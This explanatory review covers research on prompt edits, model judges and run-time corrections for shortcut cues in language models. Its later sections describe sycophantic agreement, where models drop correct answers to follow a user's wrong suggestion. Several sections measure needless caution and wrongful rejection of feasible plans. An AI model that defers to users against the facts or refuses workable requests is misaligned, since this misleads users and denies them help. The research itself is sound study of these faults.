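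The study used only one question, and the correct answer was always to drive, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving in every situation would also have scored 20 out of 20.

The follow-up began when Jo's interview-coaching product, InterviewMate, sometimes answered "walk" during routine testing. Its prompt included STAR but had grown to more than 60 lines. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) compared this prompt with the original ten-line one on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The short prompt produced the right answer in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat test. The product's prompt produced it in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Jo withdrew the earlier suggestion that the first study validated the product's design.

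Jo attributes the failure to instructions that make the model answer before it reasons, such as "lead with specifics". The direct evidence is a single manual test, in which the model opened with "Walk", went through the STAR steps, wrote that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving.

The scored trials mostly don't fit this pattern, because in most of them the model never wrote down the deciding fact, that the car had to be at the car wash, even after its answer. None of the 20 answers mentioned it with the profile that scored zero, and seven did with the other profile, including only two of the six correct ones.

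Other parts of the product's prompt could be responsible. The model was instructed to answer in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps, and to play a job candidate. Jo did not remove these instructions one at a time. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so we can't tell how much STAR contributed to the perfect score. The results show that an edit that works alone can fail inside a longer prompt, so developers should test it in the prompt they will use.

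### Warning the model about impossible tasks

Wu and colleagues tested three short prompt additions on all 1,145 impossible plans in SaliTrap. The first told the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the basic requirements of the task, and to stop if they didn't. The second required the model to begin by stating in one sentence whether the plan was feasible. The third warned that the question might contain an impossible premise. The table shows how often each model identified the problem and declined to carry out the plan.

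| Addition | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check the requirements | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Give a verdict first | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Warning | 47.8% | 34.7% |

The gains range from about 18 to 31 percentage points. Requiring a verdict helped least, although it almost eliminated answers that never questioned the plan. For GLM-5.1, such answers fell from 27.1% to 0.2%, but the model still handled fewer than half of the plans correctly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rigid format sometimes produced a verdict that did not affect the rest of the answer.

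A related experiment retested cases in which a model had identified the problem but carried out the plan anyway. A hint that the premise might be impossible corrected 60% of these cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 99% for GLM-5.1. Telling the models that the question was a trap corrected at least 90% for each of the four models tested. That prompt reveals most of the answer, so the result reflects the models' knowledge and doesn't show how they would respond to a user who hasn't spotted the problem.

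Wu and colleagues report results only for impossible tasks, and all three additions encourage the model to object, so we don't know how much of the gain reflects better judgement. If the requirements check also made GLM-5.1 wrongly reject an extra 31% of feasible plans, the model would be no better than before at telling feasible plans from impossible ones.

### Scoring edits on pairs

Li and colleagues did test prompt edits on both halves of their question pairs, where a hidden constraint applies in one version and not in the other. They gave four models three additions: an instruction to think step by step, one to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and one to break the goal into steps or resources. An edit's effect on selectivity is the change in cautious answers when the constraint applies, minus the change when it doesn't:

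change in S = change in p(Active) − change in p(Removed)

| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Li and colleagues planned these 12 comparisons in advance. If no edit had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test. After correcting for this, they found one significant change, the gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1, which was already among the most selective models. The margins of error were between 0.02 and 0.08, so the experiment could have missed small gains.

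The prompt edit raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on Active questions by only 0.4 percentage points, and it raised the rate of needless caution by 4.9 points. There was room for a larger gain, since the model was right less than half the time when something had to be at the destination. Listing the conditions should help in cases like the car wash, where one condition is that the car is there.

The answer format may be one reason why these edits did so little. The models had to put their choice on the first line, so any list in the visible answer came after the choice. Only a model that reasoned privately beforehand could use such a list to decide. Jo blames this order for the failure of STAR.

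A fourth edit was an instruction to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether the answer would still work. Li and colleagues left it out of the planned comparisons because it hints at the contrast they were measuring. With this edit, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on Active questions hardly changed, but its rate of needless caution rose by 31 points, which cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

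### A higher total with worse answers on the targeted questions

The instruction to list the conditions had looked much better on the earlier test of 500 everyday questions, where Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly in all ten attempts. Li and colleagues then split the result by question type, and their percentages correspond to the following counts.

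| Type of question | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint applies | 142 | 95 (66.9%) | 81 (57.0%) | −14 |
| Constraint removed | 141 | 40 (28.4%) | 82 (58.2%) | +42 |
| Variants and controls | 217 | 121 (55.8%) | 126 (58.1%) | +5 |
| All | 500 | 256 (51.2%) | 289 (57.8%) | +33 |

The edit was meant to help the model notice hidden constraints, but accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the questions that tested this. Overall accuracy rose because the model did much better on questions without a hidden constraint.

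Li and colleagues conclude that the total made a harmful edit look like a fix, which is true for the targeted failure. But the average of the accuracies with and without the constraint rose from 47.7% to 57.6%, so the edit may have corrected a different fault, Llama's excessive caution. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm in use. The test questions were not minimal pairs, so the average only roughly measures selectivity.

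For GPT-5.4, the same edit raised the number of correct answers from 102 to 117 when the constraint applied and from 83 to 100 when it didn't. Because both numbers rose, one-sided scoring can't explain why the gain disappeared on the stricter pairs. The two tests used different questions and scoring, and Li and colleagues don't attribute the disagreement to any one factor. The answer format is a plausible cause, because the earlier test allowed free-form answers, in which the model could list the conditions before choosing.

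### Instructions for model judges

Language models that judge other models' answers can also rely on shortcuts. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied a preference for answers that display citations. They paired answers with the same content and added source labels and similar material to one of them. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with the additions 85.8% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash preferred it about half the time. Extra length did not explain the effect, and source labels alone were among the strongest triggers.

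The team then tried increasingly strict instructions, from a warning about citations, through an instruction to put correctness first, to a rule that required a tie unless the answers differed in substance. In a set of nearly equal pairs, GPT-5.5 had chosen the slightly worse answer, which had citations, 50.5% of the time. The strict instructions reduced this to zero. People also mostly called these pairs ties, so the extra ties were appropriate.

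The instructions made the models' choices worse on another set of 100 pairs, in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the cited one left out or weakened a necessary step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of the pairs. With the instruction to put correctness first, Claude chose the plain answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and they called the rest ties. Under the strictest rule, these figures fell to between 11% and 15%, and GPT-5.5's fell to 2%.

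Zhao and colleagues report that the strictest rule lowered Claude's accuracy by 89 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 98 points compared with no warning, so both judges must have chosen the better answer almost every time before the edit. Citations had hardly misled them on these pairs, and telling them to ignore this harmless cue also made them ignore a real difference in quality. The team included the strictest rule as a stress test, but Claude's and DeepSeek's accuracy began to fall with milder wording.

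A developer could easily miss this over-correction because it showed up only in pairs with a moderate difference in quality. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues avoided most of the loss by splitting the task into two steps. A model first rewrote each answer as a standard record that left out citations but kept details such as missing support. It then compared the records. The judges chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time, but the method cost more than five times as much. Because the first step records missing support, it already does part of the judging.

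More detailed instructions can have a similar effect even when they don't target a particular cue. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge 600 answers to very difficult questions, with the verified answers available for comparison. They used a minimal prompt, a short one with four examples, and a long one with detailed rules, a reasoning procedure and more examples. Each model judged every answer at two levels of reasoning effort.

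They grouped the answers by how much the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 answers. The table shows accuracy on the rest.

| Prompt | 124 answers with at least 90% agreement | 47 answers with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 98.1% | 61.8% |
| Short | 97.7% | 65.0% |
| Long | 93.6% | 66.3% |

Compared with the minimal prompt, the long one avoided 43 errors on the ambiguous answers and added 112 on the clearer ones. Only the loss on the clearer answers was statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%, because so many answers were easy.

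The long prompt seems mainly to have made the judges stricter, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Based on the error rates that Vaugrante and Hagendorff report, judges wrongly accepted about 330 answers with the minimal prompt and 249 with the long one, while wrongful rejections rose from about 76 to 226.

The loss may be overstated, however, because the study treated the majority verdict of the same 60 combinations as the truth for the clearer answers. If judges with the long prompt spotted a real mistake that most others missed, the study counted them as wrong. The effect also varied by model. With the long prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro made 44 of the 159 errors on clearer answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash became more accurate.

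### Rewording and reformatting

Any edit also changes a prompt's wording and layout, which could affect the answers regardless of what the edit means. Çelebi and Penczynski measured this with instructions that researchers had written for human annotators. Models had to tell promises from empty talk in one task and judge how many steps ahead a player was thinking in the other two. The team tested a large and a small model from both the GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 families, using either the full instructions or a minimal version.

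They compared the standard layout with four others, such as plain text and lists without headings. With the full instructions, 2 of the 48 comparisons showed a significant difference. With the minimal version, 12 did, eight favouring an alternative layout and four the standard one. Half of the 12 came from the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B.

The team reworded the full instructions by translating them into Turkish or German and back into English. Without worked examples, this changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model. With examples, the smaller models' accuracy sometimes changed, but in no consistent direction. Adding irrelevant text had no significant effect on GPT-5.4. Prompt length alone may therefore not explain why STAR failed in the InterviewMate prompt, although the tasks and models were different.

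The content of the instructions mattered far more. Replacing the minimal version with the full one raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 47.4% to 81.3% on one strategy task and from 49.6% to 81.0% on the other. On the promise task, where the categories are familiar, accuracy rose only from 73.2% to 74.2%. Extra reasoning compensated poorly for the definitions missing from the minimal prompt, lowering accuracy by 11.5 points on one strategy task and raising it by 19.7 on the other. On both tasks, the full instructions without extra reasoning gave higher accuracy.

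These results come from messages that two human annotators agreed on, so they may understate how much wording matters in borderline cases. The instructions also used unusually well-defined categories. With a vaguer prompt or a smaller model, a developer should compare an edit with several neutral rewordings of the original prompt. If the rewordings move the score by three points in either direction, a three-point gain from the edit is weak evidence that the edit helped.

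Çelebi and Penczynski suggest treating answers that stay stable under rewording as a sign that a prompt contains enough detail. But a model can be consistently wrong. Six of the seven open models that Li and colleagues examined preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car wash question.

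## Correcting predictions at run time

A prompt edit relies on the model to discount a cue. Developers can instead vary the cue in each input and combine the model's answers to the different versions. This needs no retraining and, in its simplest form, no access to the model's weights.

Matton and colleagues call their method counterfactual test-time augmentation. For each input, it has three steps:

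1. An editor, either a simple program or another language model, writes one version of the input for each value of the cue and leaves the rest alone.
2. The model scores every version.
3. A weighted average of these scores replaces the model's original score.

If p(s) is the model's score for the version with cue value *s*, and w(s) is the weight of that version, then:

corrected score = Σ w(s) × p(s), where the weights add up to 1

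The simplest choice is to weight every version equally. In the product-recall example, the editor writes one version of each article with "recall" in the headline (λ = 2.08) and one without it (λ = −1.50).

| Article | Score from the body alone | Version with "recall" | Version without "recall" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" in headline, weak body | 20% | 67% | 5% | 36% |
| "Recall" in headline, middling body | 40% | 84% | 13% | 49% |
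| No "recall" in headline, strong body | 80% | 97% | 47% | 72% |

The average doesn't depend on an article's original headline, because the editor produces the same two versions whatever that headline was. The average also ranks the articles correctly, whereas the classifier's original scores of 67%, 84% and 47% ranked the article with the strongest body last.

Fixed weights always preserve the ranking if the log-odds formula holds. Each version's log-odds equal the content's log-odds plus a constant, so stronger content raises every version's score and therefore the average. But the average is not the right probability, since the weak article gets 36% although its body supports only 20%, and the strong one gets 72% instead of 80%.

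The 36% happens to be close to 33%, the correct score in use for the weak article. But the method removes all of the cue's influence, including the part that is justified, so an article with the same body and no "recall" in the headline would also get 36%, although its correct score in use is 12.5%.

### Choosing the weights

Matton and colleagues prove that a different set of weights gives exactly the score from the content alone. Each version's weight has to equal the share of training examples with that content that had that cue value. For the weak article, the weight of the version with "recall" is:

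0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

The other version gets a weight of 0.76, so the weighted average is 0.24 × 66.7% + 0.76 × 5.3% = 20%. For the strong article, the version with "recall" gets a weight of 0.66, because articles with similar bodies usually had the word in their headlines.

Someone without the training data can't calculate these weights, but may be able to estimate them from the model. Matton and colleagues weight each version by the probability the language model assigns to it. This works only if the model has learned how often such texts occurred in training. The versions must also be equally natural apart from the cue, since a clumsy edit would get a low weight for its wording rather than its cue.

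Their full procedure, Select-CTTA, uses a batch of unlabelled inputs to decide whether to trust the model's weights. It makes three checks:

- **Strength:** Changing the cue has to move the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average. If the effect is smaller, the choice of weights hardly matters.
- **Balance:** The median weight of any one version must not exceed 0.8. A higher value may mean that the editor or the model favours that version for reasons unrelated to the content.
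- **Agreement:** The version that favours label 1 should get more weight when the content also favours label 1, as when the weight rose from 0.24 to 0.66 in the recall example. The rank correlation has to be at least 0.5.

If any check fails, the procedure uses equal weights. Under the method's assumptions, using equal weights unnecessarily only distorts the probabilities, whereas bad weights can also make the ranking worse.

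### Results when the cue reverses

Matton and colleagues tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. Each solution ended with a user saying that it was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure. In the other, the models read a biography and decided whether the person was an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the cue.

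In the fine-tuning data, the researchers attached the opinion "incorrect" to 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones, and 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men. The researchers reversed these associations in the test data, so a model that relied on either cue would usually be wrong.

The table shows AUROC, the probability that a random example with label 1 gets a higher score than a random example with label 0. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows results for models fine-tuned on balanced data, in which the cue doesn't predict the label.

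| Task and fine-tuning | Original input | Equal weights | Model's weights | Select-CTTA | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, all tokens | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths, none | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.621 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, all tokens | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
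| Occupation, none | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.792 | – |

"All tokens" means that the models learned to predict the input text as well as the answer. The probabilities they assigned to text then reflected the training data, and the model's weights worked well. On the occupation task, these weights also reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies to 5 percentage points, from 18 with equal weights. When the models were fine-tuned to predict only the answer, the model's weights did worse than equal weights, and Select-CTTA chose equal weights every time.

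On the occupation task, the method matched or came close to balanced training. On maths, Select-CTTA beat balanced training on all tokens (0.725 against 0.688), but balanced training on the answer alone reached 0.791. Matton and colleagues suggest that the model's weights helped on maths because they contain a second judgement of the solution. A model that has learned to associate the opinion "correct" with good solutions assigns a higher probability to the version with that opinion when the solution looks good.

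Better rankings did not always produce right answers. After answer-only fine-tuning, Select-CTTA's accuracy on maths was 52.1% with the usual cut-off of 50%, barely better than guessing. The choice of cue values probably explains much of this low accuracy. In training, both "correct" and "unsure" appeared mostly with correct solutions, so two of the three versions raise the score. The log-odds formula implies that the equal-weight average would then exceed 50% for any solution with more than a 13% chance of being correct on its content alone. A developer with some labelled examples could choose a better cut-off.

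A cue value that seems neutral can cause the same problem. On maths, the all-token models had an AUROC of 0.700 both when scoring only the version with the "unsure" opinion and when using equal weights. But the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 45 percentage points with the "unsure" version alone, compared with 15 with equal weights.

The released models, without fine-tuning, followed the user's opinion on maths so closely that their AUROC was 0.113, and averaging raised it to only 0.609. Gender affected their occupation judgements much less, so there was little to correct.

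A test with reversed associations also favours any method that ignores the cue. When the test data kept the training associations, the all-token models scored 0.961 on maths and 0.988 on occupation with the original input. Select-CTTA lowered these scores to 0.725 and 0.921. Removing the influence of users' opinions about solutions over-corrects if those opinions are usually right.

### What the editor has to get right

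The method corrects only cues that the developer has already identified. Because the model itself hasn't changed, any other shortcut remains.

It also requires an editor that can change the cue without changing the fact that determines the correct answer. This was easy for the maths task, where a program could swap the last sentence, but it is harder for headlines. Adding "recall" to a headline about faulty brakes may imply that a recall took place, which is what the classifier has to decide.

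For the biographies, Claude Opus changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and Claude Sonnet checked the results. Matton and colleagues excluded paralegal biographies that Opus couldn't rewrite for both genders, which isn't possible with real inputs. Creating the reversed test set also required editing at least 456 of its 582 biographies. The method may work less well on unedited text.

Even a fluent edit can change features it was not meant to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. After a language model reversed the sentiment of texts and then reversed it back, the scores did not return to their original distribution. The rewrites had also changed features such as typos, tone and length.

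To correct for this, they compare the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original, so that both texts have been through the editor. The editor's side effects then cancel out on average, provided their effect on the score is additive and doesn't depend on the direction of the edit. For the recall classifier, this would mean rewriting both versions of an article instead of comparing an untouched original with an edited copy.

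An earlier method has the model edit its own input. In *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, Cotta and Maddison (2024) had models remove the cue, insert a randomly chosen value and predict the label. The models usually did this three times, and the majority prediction was used. Bias was measured as the difference in positive predictions between groups with different cue values. The method reduced bias in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model, compared with 14 for the best of six instructions to avoid bias. On average, it changed F1 by no more than 0.05.

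In Matton and colleagues' tests without fine-tuning, this earlier method scored 0.552 on maths and 0.777 on occupation, somewhat lower than equal weights. The exact edits on the maths task may explain part of that difference.

These methods need several model calls per input. Three rounds of Cotta and Maddison's method take at least nine, and they used a single round with GPT-4 Turbo because of the price. Equal weighting with two cue values takes two scoring calls plus the editing. Correcting several cues together multiplies the number of versions, so one cue with three values and another with two would need six versions. Taking the weights from the model instead of setting them equal also requires text probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

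Extra calls are much less useful if they leave the cue in place. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer several paraphrases of each question and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points across six benchmarks, at two to six times the cost. The benchmarks contained no planted shortcut. If a question included the user's opinion, a faithful paraphrase would normally keep it, so voting over paraphrases would not cancel its influence.

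### Switching off the parts that carry a cue

A developer with access to a model's internals can disable the components that carry a cue without changing the input. Eshuijs and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 by disabling the attention heads they had identified as linking the planted actors' names to the predicted label.

Switching these heads off weakened the effect of the names. It probably also lowers accuracy on reviews in which a name points to the right label, because the model loses a useful cue. The averaging method had the same drawback on unreversed data.

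Once a developer has found the heads, each prediction takes only one run of the model, but finding them takes more work than writing an editing rule.

The approach also works, at least in part, on a cue that nobody planted: the user's opinion. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a user suggested a wrong answer. Some attention heads carried the user's opinion several layers before the model retrieved its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling a small set of these heads removed most of the agreement with the user and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma 2, the opinion was spread over more heads.

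Mostly the same heads carried the user's opinion when the questions had no answer letters, when the opinion came in a later message, and when the user described the answer without naming it, so the heads did more than detect one phrase. "Are you sure?" worked through different heads, which suppressed the model's first answer. As in the tests of consistency training, the suggested answers were always wrong, so the harm from ignoring correct ones is unknown.

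Disabling a component can also fail because the rest of the network compensates. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found signs of this in Gemma 2. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with three styles of agreeing with a user. Adding the flattery pattern to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the corresponding change in behaviour. Yet removing the patterns from runs in which the model was already agreeing disturbed its predictions less than 7% as much as blanking out the whole layer. A component that can produce a behaviour may not be necessary for it, so a developer has to repeat the cue tests after disabling it.
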